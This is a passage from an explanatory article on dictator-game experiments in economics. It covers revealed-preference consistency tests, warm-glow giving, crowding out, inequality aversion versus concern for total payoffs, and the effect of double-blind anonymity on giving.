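In the first round, the dictator chose $9/$2 when giving five tokens would have produced $5/$10. Since $5/$10 gives both players more than $2/$9, a dictator who values both payoffs and makes that choice must prefer $9/$2 to $2/$9. In the second round, the dictator chose $2/$9 when giving five tokens would have produced $10/$5, which gives both players more than $9/$2. That choice implies the opposite preference, so nobody who values both payoffs and ranks outcomes consistently would make both choices.

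The general rule is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If someone chose A when they could have afforded B, their choice directly reveals that they like A at least as much as B. Choosing A over B and B over C indirectly reveals that they like A at least as much as C. GARP then rules out choosing C when A would have cost less. If A and C cost the same, choosing C is allowed, because the person may like them equally. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices from a finite set of ordinary budgets obey GARP if and only if some continuous, concave, increasing utility function could have produced them.

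People make mistakes, so researchers also measure how severe a violation is. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction to which one can shrink all the budgets so that the choices no longer contradict each other. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The dictator in the example scores 0.65, because each rejected outcome would have cost only 65 per cent of the budget. By convention, a violation is severe if the index is below 0.95.

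### Andreoni and Miller's experiment

The participants were 176 students from intermediate and advanced economics courses. Each student solved eight problems, or eleven in the last session, and each problem involved dividing 40 to 100 tokens. A token was worth one to four points to the person who received it, and a point was worth ten cents. The experimenters drew one problem at random for payment and matched each student with another as the recipient.

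When a token was worth the same to both people, students gave away 23 per cent on average, almost the same share as Forsythe's dictators. They gave more when tokens were worth more to the recipient. The average gift rose from 8.0 of 40 tokens when a token was worth three times as much to the giver to 12.8 when it was worth three times as much to the recipient.

Andreoni and Miller checked the students' choices against GARP and two related axioms. Only 18 students violated any of them, and only three did so severely. About 90 per cent therefore made no inconsistent choice, and ignoring minor violations, the choices of over 98 per cent were consistent with maximising some utility function. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78 per cent of simulated people choosing at random violated the axioms on eight budgets, and 95 per cent did on eleven.

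Many students followed one of the three types exactly. Forty (22.7 per cent) were perfectly selfish, 25 (14.2 per cent) always equalised payoffs and 11 (6.2 per cent) always gave the tokens to the person for whom they were worth more. Six of those 11 kept everything when the tokens were worth the same to both players, so they would have looked selfish in an ordinary dictator game.

Andreoni and Miller assigned the remaining 57 per cent to the nearest type and estimated a CES function for each group. Their estimates imply the following gifts, as shares of the tokens:

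| Group | $1 becomes $3 | $1 stays $1 | $1 becomes 33 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly selfish | 23% | 5% | 1% |
| Nearly equalising | 32% | 38% | 45% |
| Nearly total-maximising | 78% | 28% | 4% |

Even the nearly selfish group gives a noticeable amount when the recipient gains more from each token than the giver loses. The nearly equalising group gives more tokens as the recipient's gain per token shrinks relative to the giver's loss, but the increase is smaller than it would be if they always equalised payoffs.

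The CES form assumes that more money for either player is never a bad thing. Andreoni and Miller tested this with 34 of the students, who saw fixed splits of the tokens and chose how much every token was worth, from nothing to ten cents. Choosing a lower value reduced both players' earnings. Students chose the full ten cents 88 per cent of the time, but eight chose less at least once, mostly when the other person was due to get far more than they were, so for a minority, concern for the recipient can turn into something closer to jealousy.

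### Fifty choices each, and a replication in Japan

Eight or eleven choices are too few to estimate one person's preferences with much confidence. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) therefore had 76 Berkeley undergraduates make 50 choices each. For each choice, the computer drew a budget line at random, and the student clicked on the combination of payoffs they wanted.

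Over 50 choices, almost every student contradicted themselves at least once. Only eight had no GARP violations, and all eight kept everything every time. Most violations were small, though. The efficiency index was above 0.90 for 71 per cent of the students and above 0.95 for 54 per cent, while simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.60, and only 12 out of 25,000 got above 0.90. Random choosers facing just eight such budgets averaged 0.91, so a high index is much stronger evidence of consistency after 50 choices than after eight.

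Fisman and colleagues estimated a separate CES function for each of the 45 students who were neither almost entirely selfish nor too inconsistent. Few were pure types. About half had a value of ρ between 0.1 and 0.9, which means they kept a larger share when giving became more expensive. Just under a third had clearly negative values and kept a smaller share. So concern for the total was more common than concern for equality among these students, whereas Andreoni and Miller had found more equalisers than total-maximisers. The published version, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), added an experiment with three-person budgets and another with step-shaped budgets, which can expose preferences too irregular for the standard theory.

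Xue and Ohtsubo (2020), in *Altruistic Preferences in the Dictator Game*, repeated Andreoni and Miller's experiment with students at Kobe University in Japan. In a study with small stakes, 85 per cent of 78 students never violated GARP, and in another with stakes about five times as large, 81 per cent of 58 students never did. The mix of types was quite different from the American one, as these shares of exact and near fits show:

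| Study | Selfish | Equalising | Total-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Miller | 47.2% | 30.4% | 22.4% |
| Xue and Ohtsubo, small stakes | 15.6% | 72.7% | 11.7% |
| Xue and Ohtsubo, larger stakes | 32.8% | 50.0% | 17.2% |

The small-stakes row leaves out one student who gave away every token in every problem. Equalisers were significantly rarer when more money was involved. The gap between the countries could come from culture, but the Americans were also economics students, and Xue and Ohtsubo didn't design their studies to separate these causes.

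### What consistency proves

These experiments show that generous dictators are not just confused and picking numbers at random, since random choices would contradict one another much more often. They also show that generosity responds to prices in much the same way as spending on oneself. *Altruism in Experiments*, a survey by Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2007), draws the same conclusion from the wider literature.

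Consistency is much weaker evidence about motives. A person who keeps everything passes the test automatically. So does a person who follows the rule "make it equal" without thinking about the recipient, as Xue and Ohtsubo point out. They also raise the possibility that people are confused, and apply a habit that works well in daily life to a laboratory game where it doesn't belong. Their choices would then be consistent but mistaken. A dictator who gives to look good could be just as consistent if the same audience was present each time.

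Consistency within one experiment also doesn't carry over to the next. Andreoni and Miller used their estimates to predict average gifts in other dictator games, and the predictions were fairly accurate. But they left out two prominent double-blind experiments, in which the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what and average giving was only 9.2 and 15 per cent. They did so because the procedure seemed to alter the environment significantly, and they allow for this in principle by letting preferences depend on the setting as well as on the payoffs. This is sensible, but it means the utility function they estimated describes people in that classroom, under those rules.

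The budgets also make it hard to tell altruism from the pleasure of giving. The recipients in Andreoni and Miller's experiment and in the Berkeley and Kobe experiments started with nothing, so whatever they got came from the dictator. Someone who wants the recipient to have $5 and someone who wants the experience of giving $5 would both give $5.

### Warm glow

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, proposed that donors aren't indifferent between their own gifts and other people's. They get some satisfaction, a warm glow, from giving itself. In a dictator game, this adds the gift x to the utility function:

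U = U(d, r, x).

The dictator is a pure altruist if x makes no separate difference, and is moved by warm glow alone if r makes no difference. Andreoni called the mixture of the two motives impure altruism.

To separate the motives, an experimenter has to change the gift needed to reach a given outcome. Suppose the dictator starts with D and the recipient with R. After a gift of x they have D − x and R + x, which always add up to D + R. A pure altruist looks at this total, decides how much the recipient should end up with, say r*, and gives the difference:

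x = r* − R.

If the experimenter moves t dollars from the dictator to the recipient before the game begins, the total stays the same, and so does r*. The gift therefore falls by exactly t, or to zero if it was smaller than t. For example, a pure altruist who wants to end with $14 and leave the recipient with $6 gives $4 when the starting split is $18/$2 and $1 when it is $15/$5.

A dictator who also feels a warm glow gives more than $1 in the second case. A gift of $1 would restore the $14/$6 split and the same trade-off between the two payoffs, but the next dollar would be the second one given instead of the fifth. If the first few dollars bring the most pleasure, the dictator will want to give more. At the other extreme is someone who cares nothing for the recipient and has, for example, the utility function ln(d) + (2/7)·ln(x). This person always gives two-ninths of the endowment, which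 is $4 out of $18 and $3.33 out of $15. Even this dictator gives slightly less in the second case, because they start with $3 less.

The argument holds only if each extra dollar given adds less pleasure than the one before. If every dollar added the same amount, a warm-glow giver who also cared about the payoffs would cut the gift by the full $3, just like a pure altruist. A drop of less than $3 is evidence against pure altruism, but a drop of exactly $3 wouldn't rule out warm glow.

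### Moving three dollars

If donors are pure altruists, a government grant to a charity, paid for by taxing the donors, should reduce private donations dollar for dollar, which economists call complete crowding out. Field estimates of crowding out are far lower. *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis* (Bolton and Katok, 1998) cites a range of 5 to 28 per cent.

*An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) had earlier found crowding out of about 71 per cent in a laboratory game where three people contributed to a common fund. Bolton and Katok objected that this result couldn't show why people contributed. If players care about one another's payoffs, that game has several equilibria, so a group of pure altruists might contribute less, the same or more after the tax, depending on what each expected of the others. Bolton and Katok used the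 dictator game because it avoids this problem.

Bolton and Katok started 42 pairs of Penn State students at $18/$2 and 46 pairs at $15/$5. Students in both treatments made their decision as dictator before a coin flip determined whether it would count. To check that this uncertainty hadn't made them careless with the money, they ran another $15/$5 session with 27 dictators who knew their choice would count. Giving was much the same, so they pooled the $15/$5 data.

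About the same proportion of dictators gave nothing from $18/$2 as from $15/$5, but those who did give gave significantly less from $15/$5. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2011) report in *Impure Altruism in Dictators' Giving* that the average gift fell from $3.48 to $2.62. The estimated amount of crowding out depends on how it is measured. Korenok and colleagues divide the 86-cent drop by the $3 transfer and get 29 per cent. Bolton and Katok put crowding out at 73.7 per cent. They reduced every gift from the $18/$2 treatment by $3, stopping at zero, to estimate what pure altruists would have given, then compared the result with the actual gifts from $15/$5.

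The larger figure is a fairer test of altruism. A dictator who gives nothing from $18 can't give $3 less from $15, so even a group made up only of pure altruists and selfish people would fall short of 100 per cent on Korenok's measure. But the smaller figure would be more useful to a charity, because it shows how much better off recipients were after the transfer.

The statistical evidence against pure altruism is weak. The difference from complete crowding out is just significant in a one-sided test of the pooled data (p = 0.045), but not when the extra 27 dictators are left out (p = 0.108). The largest group of givers behaved exactly as pure altruism predicts. They gave $8 when the starting split was $18/$2 and $5 when it was $15/$5, leaving both players with $10 each time. If there was a warm glow, it showed up among the other givers.

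### Stronger tests

Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, removed the altruistic motive for giving. Each participant chose a charity, which would receive the same total whatever the participant gave, because the experimenters reduced their own donation by a dollar for every dollar the participant donated. A pure altruist, who cares only about how much the charity receives, has no reason to give under these rules, yet participants gave about 20 per cent of their endowment on average.

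This looks like warm glow in isolation, and the amount is close to what dictators give in the ordinary game, but there are other possible explanations. The donation benefited the experimenters, who saved a dollar each time. And people who are handed money and asked how much they would like to donate may feel they are supposed to donate something.

Korenok and colleagues ran the consistency test again, but gave recipients money of their own. Their 119 dictators, students at Virginia Commonwealth University, each faced 18 budgets, and in 12 of these the recipient already had some points. If dictators care only about the two final payoffs, their choices should still obey GARP. But 60 per cent of dictators violated it and 40 per cent did so severely, compared with 10 and 2 per cent in Andreoni and Miller's experiment.

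Korenok and colleagues then allowed for a taste for giving. The usual test doesn't work with three quantities (the dictator's money, the recipient's money and the gift), because choosing the gift also fixes both payoffs. They instead counted two choices as contradictory if, when making each one, the dictator could have had more of all three than the other choice provided. The choices of 66 per cent of dictators passed this test (Korenok, Millner and Razzolini 2013), compared with 40 per cent when only payoffs counted.

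Adding a third thing to care about can only make choices easier to explain, so some improvement was inevitable, but 95 per cent of simulated random choosers still failed the new test. The contrast is sharper without the 30 dictators who were selfish throughout, since they pass under any theory. Of the other 89, only 18 made choices that fit pure altruism, while 48, including those 18, made choices that fit impure altruism. The other 41 fit neither, although most of their violations were minor.

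Korenok and colleagues also used the estimates to predict Bolton and Katok's results. The predicted average gifts were $3.70 and $2.53, close to the actual $3.48 and $2.62. The researchers extended the idea to games in which the dictator can also take money from the recipient in *Taking, giving, and impure altruism in dictator games* (2014).

Warm glow can't fully explain giving either. In Engel's pooled data, dictators gave a smaller share of their endowment when recipients had more money relative to them, and this ratio predicted average giving almost perfectly. A dictator who cared only about the act of giving would have no reason to consider how much money the recipient had. Konow (2009), in *Mixed Feelings*, also ruled out warm glow as the sole motive, using experiments that recorded both what people gave and how giving affected their feelings.

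### When the same transfer has different effects

The experimental results differ most on how much a transfer crowds out giving. Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, used the same starting amounts as Bolton and Katok, but the recipient was a charity that the participant picked from a list. They also described the starting amounts in two ways. Some participants learned only how much they and the charity had. Others learned that they had been given $20 and had paid a tax that went to the charity. Crowding out was close to zero under the plain description and close to complete under the tax description.

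Neither theory easily explains this. The final payoffs available were the same under either description, and so were the voluntary gifts needed to reach them. A fixed taste for voluntary giving should therefore have produced the same partial crowding out both times. People who know the charity's money was taken from their own may count it as something they have already given, while people who don't know this may simply decide what share of their remaining money to give. Someone who gives a fifth of whatever they hold will give $3.60 from $18 and $3 from $15, which is the pattern warm glow would produce, even if they get no pleasure from giving.

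Bolton and Katok found a similar problem in their own data. In an experiment published in 1995, they had given students from the same university the same amounts of money as in the $15/$5 treatment, but called the task a game between "Player A" and "Player B". In the later experiment, they described the task as dividing money that had already been "provisionally distributed", and dictators gave much more. Bolton and Katok suggested that people give to meet an obligation, and that a competitive game creates less of one. On this account, the warm glow is partly relief at having done one's duty, and its strength depends on what dictators think they ought to do in the situation.

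## Dislike of inequality and concern for the total

About one dictator in six gives exactly half. Someone who gives for the pleasure of it has no particular reason to stop there, but someone who dislikes unequal payoffs does. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), built a theory on this dislike, which economists call inequality aversion. For a dictator who ends up with d and a recipient who ends up with r, the utility function is

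U = d − α·max(r − d, 0) − β·max(d − r, 0).

The expression max(r − d, 0) is the recipient's lead over the dictator, or zero if the recipient has no lead. So α measures how much the dictator minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. (This α is unrelated to the one in the CES formula.) If α and β are both zero, the dictator is selfish.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β. They base this on a 1989 study in which people ranked pairs of payoffs for themselves and someone else. People strongly disliked getting less than the other person, and many also disliked getting more, though less strongly. Fehr and Schmidt also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. They consider it implausible that someone would throw away a dollar just to reduce their own lead, which a person with a β of 1 would be willing to do.

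### Half or nothing

Suppose the dictator gives x out of $10, where x is no more than $5. The dictator is then ahead by 10 − 2x, and

U = (10 − x) − β(10 − 2x) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)x.

Each dollar given costs the dictator $1 but narrows the gap by $2, so it changes the dictator's utility by 2β − 1. If β is above 0.5, this change is positive, and the dictator keeps giving until both players have $5. If β is below 0.5, the dictator gives nothing. Nobody gives more than $5, because that would cost money and also leave the dictator with less than the recipient.

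| Gift | Utility if β = 0.6 | Utility if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4.0 | 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7.0 |
| $2 | 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 | 8 − 0.3 × 6 = 6.2 |
| $5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

To predict how many people do each, Fehr and Schmidt took their parameters from the ultimatum game. A recipient offered a share s of the money is behind by 1 − 2s if they accept, while a refusal leaves both players with nothing. They accept if s − α(1 − 2s) is at least zero, which means that s must be at least α/(1 + 2α). A recipient who insists on a third of the money therefore has an α of 1. Fehr and Schmidt used proposers' offers to estimate β in a similar way:

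| α | Share of people | β | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.25 | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.6 | 40% |
| 4 | 10% | | |

If dictators are like these people, 40 per cent should split the money evenly and 60 per cent should give nothing. The average gift would be 20 per cent, which is close to what Forsythe's dictators gave. But the predicted distribution is badly wrong. About 47 per cent of the dictators in Engel's data gave an amount other than nothing or exactly half, which the theory rules out for almost everyone. Fehr and Schmidt themselves called the half-or-nothing prediction "clearly refuted by the data".

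### How to get gifts in between

Fehr and Schmidt blamed the straight lines in their formula, which they had chosen for simplicity. If a large lead bothers people more per dollar than a small one, intermediate gifts make sense. Suppose, for example, that the discomfort grows with the square of the lead:

U = (10 − x) − c(10 − 2x)².

Giving a little more is worthwhile as long as 4c(10 − 2x) is greater than 1, so the dictator stops when their lead, 10 − 2x, has shrunk to 1/(4c). With c = 1/24, they give $2 and keep a lead of $6. A more sensitive dictator with c = 1/8 gives $4.

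In *ERC*, Bolton and Ockenfels (2000) proposed another theory that allows such gifts. In their theory, people care about their own payoff and about how close their share of the total is to an equal one. When the total is fixed at $10, a dictator's share determines their lead over the recipient, so the squared formula is also an example of this theory.

However, these smooth curves can't explain gifts of exactly half. When the gap is almost closed, the remaining discomfort is tiny, but each cent given still costs the dictator a cent. A dictator who can choose any amount will therefore stop just short of half. *Preferences over Income Distributions* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2007) makes this point about Ockenfels and Bolton's theory. Restricting gifts to whole dollars partly hides the problem, since a dictator who would like to give $4.70 may round up to $5.

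A formula with both the straight-line and squared terms can produce all three kinds of behaviour. Dictators with a β above 0.5 give half, and the others give less or nothing, depending on c. This formula fits the data better, but an extra parameter for each person makes the theory harder to refute with a single dictator game.

### Estimates of α and β

Researchers have since estimated the two parameters many times. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. The average α was 0.467 (95 per cent interval 0.302 to 0.642) and the average β was 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396). An earlier version of the paper, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), covered 26 articles and had slightly lower averages of 0.426 and 0.290.

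A person who is ahead and has a β of 0.331 would pay up to 49 cents to give the other person a dollar. In the ordinary dictator game, giving a dollar costs a dollar, so by the straight-line formula this person would keep everything. But β varies a lot from person to person, so the average describes individuals poorly.

Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann measured β for individual people in an experiment that Engelmann and Strobel describe. Dictators chose between keeping all of £20 and an equal split that gave each player £x, for every whole number x from 0 to 20. Someone who starts to prefer the equal split at about £12 has a β of about 0.4, since 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 12. Of the 72 participants, 61 chose consistently, and the amounts at which they switched to the equal split covered the whole range. Two preferred the equal split even when both players got nothing, and five chose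 it only when they would still get £20 themselves. The researchers also measured α and found that 38 per cent of participants violated the assumption that α is at least as large as β.

Estimates of α depend heavily on the type of experiment. In games where other people's decisions also affect the payoffs, such as the ultimatum game, the raw average in Nunnari and Pozzi's data is 0.63. When one person decides alone, the average is 0.12 and the median is slightly below zero. Nunnari and Pozzi think the estimates from games reflect reciprocity as well as dislike of inequality. A recipient who refuses a low offer may do so more to punish the proposer than to close the gap. Dictators have nobody to punish, so the lower average is a better guide to their preferences. It suggests that many of them don't much mind being behind.

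### Helping someone who is already ahead

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, argued that people mainly want to increase the total, and care most about whoever has the least. Cox and Sadiraj (2005), in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences*, write this theory as a formula, which for two players is

U = (1 − γ)·d + γ·[δ·min(d, r) + (1 − δ)·(d + r)].

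Here γ is the weight the dictator puts on the common good rather than on their own money, and δ determines how much of that weight goes to the worse-off player rather than to the total. Economists call these preferences quasi-maximin, because "maximin" means making the smallest payoff as large as possible.

When the dictator is ahead, an extra dollar for the recipient raises the dictator's utility by β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula and by γ in Charness and Rabin's. When the dictator is behind, that extra dollar lowers utility by α in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, but in Charness and Rabin's it still raises utility, by the smaller amount γ(1 − δ).

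A dictator dividing $10 has more than the recipient until they give half, so the ordinary game can't settle this disagreement. Charness and Rabin's straight-line formula also predicts gifts of either half or nothing, so it explains the gifts in between no better.

Charness and Rabin therefore gave students in Barcelona and Berkeley choices between two pairs of payoffs. In the table, the dictator's payoff comes first. A hundred units were worth $1 in Berkeley and about 70 cents in Barcelona.

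| Option 1 | Option 2 | Place | Dictators | Chose option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 / 400 | 400 / 750 | Berkeley | 26 | 69% |
| 400 / 400 | 375 / 750 | Barcelona | 48 | 48% |
| 400 / 400 | 375 / 750 | Berkeley | 32 | 50% |
| 200 / 800 | 0 / 0 | Berkeley | 36 | 0% |
| 600 / 300 | 500 / 700 | Barcelona | 36 | 33% |
| 700 / 200 | 600 / 600 | Berkeley | 22 | 73% |
| 800 / 0 | 400 / 400 | Berkeley | 32 | 22% |

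An inequality-averse dictator should always prefer 400 units each to 400 for themselves and 750 for the recipient, but only 31 per cent chose the equal split. About half of dictators let the recipient have 750 even when it cost them 25 units and left them with much less than the recipient. Charness and Rabin consider the 31 per cent their best evidence for inequality aversion, although some of these people may have just wanted to avoid being beaten.

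The choice between 200/800 and 0/0 resembles a recipient's choice in the ultimatum game, except that nobody has made an unfair offer. Under the straight-line formula, anyone with an α above one-third should choose 0/0. In Fehr and Schmidt's calibration, that is 70 per cent of people, yet none of the 36 dictators did so. This suggests that people refuse ultimatum offers more to punish the proposer than to avoid inequality. But in another version, only 9 per cent of responders chose 0/0 even after the other player had turned down a 500/500 split. Charness and Rabin acknowledge that this weakens the comparison, since these students rarely turned down the money in either version.

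Dictators cared about their relative position. When they could give up 100 units to give the recipient 400 more, 73 per cent agreed if both would end up with 600, but only 33 per cent agreed if they would end up behind. Part of that difference could be due to location, since one choice was tested in Berkeley and the other in Barcelona. Dislike of inequality can explain the rest if people dislike being behind, and concern for the total can explain it if people care less about someone who is better off.

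Charness and Rabin report that their theory is consistent with 97 per cent of the 232 dictator choices, compared with 75 per cent for inequality aversion and 68 per cent for pure selfishness. The 97 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because they counted a choice as consistent if any allowed parameter values could explain it, and in five of the seven rows their theory allows either option. The choices that inequality aversion cannot explain are more informative, because they all come from the first three rows, where dictators chose to help someone get ahead of them.

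### Tripling the gift

Cox and Sadiraj tested inequality aversion in a game where it makes only one prediction. The dictator and the recipient each started with $10, and the experimenters tripled whatever the dictator gave. A gift of x therefore left the dictator with 10 − x and the recipient with 10 + 3x, which put the recipient ahead by 4x. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the dictator's utility is

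U = 10 − x − 4αx.

The dictator's utility falls with every dollar given, whatever the value of α, so both selfish and inequality-averse dictators should give nothing. Making the utility function nonlinear doesn't change this prediction, because every gift still costs the dictator money and increases the inequality. Yet 19 of the 30 dictators gave something, and the average gift was $3.60. The procedure was double-blind, so dictators had little reason to give just to impress others.

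The result is clear evidence that most of these dictators had some motive other than selfishness or inequality aversion. It doesn't show which one, since a person who enjoys giving would also give here. The 11 who gave nothing could have been selfish or inequality averse.

Charness and Rabin's straight-line formula also fits the result poorly. It predicts that dictators who care enough about the total will give all $10 and the rest will give nothing, but only 13 per cent gave everything and half gave some amount in between. Cox and Sadiraj instead proposed a curved utility function similar to the CES form. In their function, the weight on the recipient's money can be lower when the recipient is ahead. A dictator with this function gives something in the tripling game if that weight is above one-quarter.

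Alexander Kritikos and Friedel Bolle found similar behaviour among German students. According to Engelmann and Strobel, 58 per cent preferred to take 10 marks and give the other person 40, rather than take 20 and give the other 10. These dictators gave up half their own money and accepted far less than the other person received to raise the total from 30 to 50 marks.

### Dividing money between two other people

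When a dictator who is ahead gives money in a two-player game, the gift both reduces inequality and helps the poorer player. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel separated these motives in a 2004 experiment with three players. The dictator received a fixed payoff and chose one of three ways to pay the other two players. Thirty first-year economics and business students made each of the choices below, with payoffs in German marks.

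| Dictator gets | Option A: others get | Option B: others get | Option C: others get | Chose A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 and 5 | 13 and 3 | 10 and 1 | 70% / 27% / 3% |
| 12 | 21 and 3 | 17 and 4 | 13 and 5 | 40% / 17% / 43% |
| 12 | 11 and 2 | 8 and 3 | 5 and 4 | 27% / 20% / 53% |
| 4 | 14 and 5 | 11 and 6 | 8 and 7 | 60% / 7% / 33% |

Option A always has the largest total. With three players, Fehr and Schmidt's formula adds up the gaps between the dictator's payoff and each of the other players' payoffs. It ranks option C first in every row except the third, where it ranks A first.

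In the first row, option C brings the richest player's payoff closer to the dictator's by making both of the other players poorer. One student in thirty chose it. In the third row, the dictator is the richest player, and a majority chose the option that was best for the poorest, even though it had the smallest total and the largest gaps between the dictator and the others. In the last row, the dictator is the poorest, and a majority chose the largest total. Engelmann and Strobel report that, in a statistical analysis of all the choices, the total and the smallest payoff both helped to predict what people chose, while inequality aversion added nothing significant.

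A three-player choice from Charness and Rabin is hard for Ockenfels and Bolton's theory to explain. The dictator could choose 575 units for each player, or 600 for themselves and 900 and 300 for the other two. The dictator gets exactly a third of the total either way, so according to the theory everyone should take the extra 25 units. But 13 of the 24 dictators chose the equal split.

Engelmann and Strobel's experiment drew two published replies in 2006. Ernst Fehr, Michael Naef and Klaus Schmidt repeated two of the games and found that economics students chose the largest total more often than in the original. Students of other subjects chose the most equal option significantly more often than economics students did. If economics students are unusually fond of large totals, the original experiment overstated how much most people care about them.

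Engelmann and Strobel answer that their students were only two or three weeks into their degrees, so their teachers had had little time to influence them. It's still possible that people who like large totals choose to study economics. Engelmann and Strobel also point out that Charness and Rabin found strong support for the same motives at Berkeley, where most participants were not economists. Gender may explain part of the disagreement. In a similar experiment by Linda Kamas and Anne Preston, 38 per cent of women but only 10 per cent of men made choices consistent with inequality aversion, and most of the economics students were men.

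The other reply came from Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, who had people vote on how to divide money among three players. They concluded that people would pay more for equality than for a larger total. Engelmann and Strobel object that the votes offered much more equality than extra money, so the comparison favoured equality. A perfectly equal split was always available in these votes but never in the 2004 experiment, and it may have a special appeal. This could matter for the dictator game too, where an equal split is nearly always available.

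A model that replaces dislike of inequality with concern for the total and the poorest player is still too simple. Cox and Sadiraj ran two four-player games in which the dictator's own payoff was constant. When the smallest payoff was also constant, only 5 of 33 dictators chose the largest total. When the total was constant instead, only 2 of 32 chose the option that gave the poorest player the most. Both of these unpopular options left the second-poorest player with much less, and Charness and Rabin's formula gives no special weight to that player's payoff.

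All these theories also assume that people judge only the final payoffs. Edi Karni, Tim Salmon and Barry Sopher had dictators divide the chances of winning a single $15 prize among three people. Only one person could win, so the final inequality was always the same. Many dictators still wanted the chances to be more equal.

### Different people, different motives

Some of these contradictions disappear if people have different motives. Fehr and Schmidt did not assume that everyone dislikes inequality. In their calibration, only 40 per cent of people mind being ahead enough to give half. Kamas and Preston had each participant make ten three-player choices. About two-thirds always chose in line with a single motive: 27 per cent of all participants were inequality averse, 25 per cent cared about the total and the poorest, and 14 per cent were selfish. But roughly three-quarters of the inequality-averse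 group seemed to mind being behind more in some choices and being ahead more in others, so no single pair of values for α and β could describe them.

Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk (2019) estimated the types from the data with a finite-mixture model, which sorts people into a small number of groups and estimates separate parameters for each. Nunnari and Pozzi report one set of these estimates for α. The last column converts each estimate into the most a person who is behind would pay to change the other person's payoff by a dollar.

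| Share of people | α | Would pay up to |
|---|---|---|
| 40.5% | −0.159 | 19 cents to add a dollar |
| 47.4% | −0.065 | 7 cents to add a dollar |
| 12.1% | 0.437 | 30 cents to remove a dollar |

A negative α means the person likes to see someone who is already ahead get more. By these estimates, nearly nine people in ten like this slightly, and a small minority strongly dislike it. The average α of −0.042 describes none of the three groups well.

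Fehr and Charness (2024), who had been on opposite sides of this debate, reviewed the evidence together and concluded that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind. This is compatible with a third or more of dictators giving nothing, since some of them might give if each dollar the recipient gets cost them less than a dollar.

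## Anonymity and the wish to look fair

Altruism, warm glow and inequality aversion all imply that dictators would give just as much if nobody could find out, whereas dictators who give to look fair would keep more. Several people might find out what a dictator gave. The recipient sees the money but usually doesn't know who left it. Other participants may learn the outcome if everyone is in the same room. The experimenter normally knows who gave what, in order to pay the dictators.

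Since around 1960, most experimenters had hidden the identities of the two people in each pair only from each other, and they called this anonymity. Hoffman and colleagues objected that the experimenter could still see who gave what. Dictators might worry that a greedy choice would affect which experiments they were invited to later. Or they might simply dislike being thought greedy, in which case their fairness would come from concern about other people's judgement rather than from their own preferences.

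### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

Hoffman and colleagues tested this idea with a double-blind procedure, in which neither the recipient nor the experimenter can tell which dictator made which choice. Fifteen students sat in one room and fourteen in another. One of the fifteen earned an extra $10 for acting as monitor and called the others up one at a time to collect an unmarked envelope. Twelve of the envelopes each held ten $1 notes and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two each held twenty blank slips.

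Each student opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, pocketed any ten of the notes and slips, and sealed the other ten in the envelope for a recipient in the second room. Every returned envelope was therefore equally thick. Because two of the envelopes had contained no money, a student who returned ten slips might never have had any, so the experimenters could not know what each dictator had done even if all of them kept everything.

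Of the 36 dictators who received money, two-thirds gave nothing and 84 per cent gave a dollar or less. Two gave half, and one gave $9. In Forsythe's $10 game, only 21 per cent had given nothing. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that giving depends mainly on what others might think, and described it as a kind of exchange in which people give money in return for esteem. If so, truly anonymous gifts should be rare. They pointed out that churches pass the collection plate around during the service, where everyone can see it.

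Their other treatments complicate this conclusion. In these, the experimenter could see every choice, but the instructions described the dictator as a seller who could name any price up to $10, which the buyer had to pay. A price of $8 left the buyer with $2. In one version, the sellers got their role by chance. In the other, twelve students took a ten-question quiz on current events, and the top six became sellers and read in their instructions that they had "earned the right" to the role.

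Sellers chosen by chance gave $2.67 on average, slightly more than Forsythe's dictators gave. Quiz winners gave only $1.25, and none of them gave half. Hoffman and colleagues could not clearly distinguish the quiz winners' gifts from those in the double-blind treatment (p = 0.09). The quiz winners therefore gave almost as little as dictators whose choices nobody could see, even though the experimenter could see theirs.

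The quiz and the sale also lowered offers in the ultimatum game. More than 85 per cent of proposers offered at least $4 when they got their role by chance and the instructions asked them to divide $10, compared with fewer than 45 per cent when they had won the quiz and were setting a price. Hoffman and colleagues recognised that students could take the phrase about earning the right as a hint to keep the money, which would be an experimenter demand effect. Their second reason for using the double-blind procedure was to remove such hints.

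### Four degrees of secrecy

Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith followed this up in 1996 by removing the secrecy a little at a time. EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games* (2006), part of an online handbook of experimental economics, describes the four versions:

| Version | What changed | What the experimenter could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Double-blind 1 | The original procedure | Nothing about any individual |
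| Double-blind 2 | No monitor and no blank envelopes | Everyone's choice, but only if all the dictators kept everything |
| Single-blind 1 | Experimenter opened each dictator's envelope at a desk | Each dictator's choice |
| Single-blind 2 | Dictator filled in a form, and the experimenter read it and paid them | Each dictator's choice, during a direct transaction |

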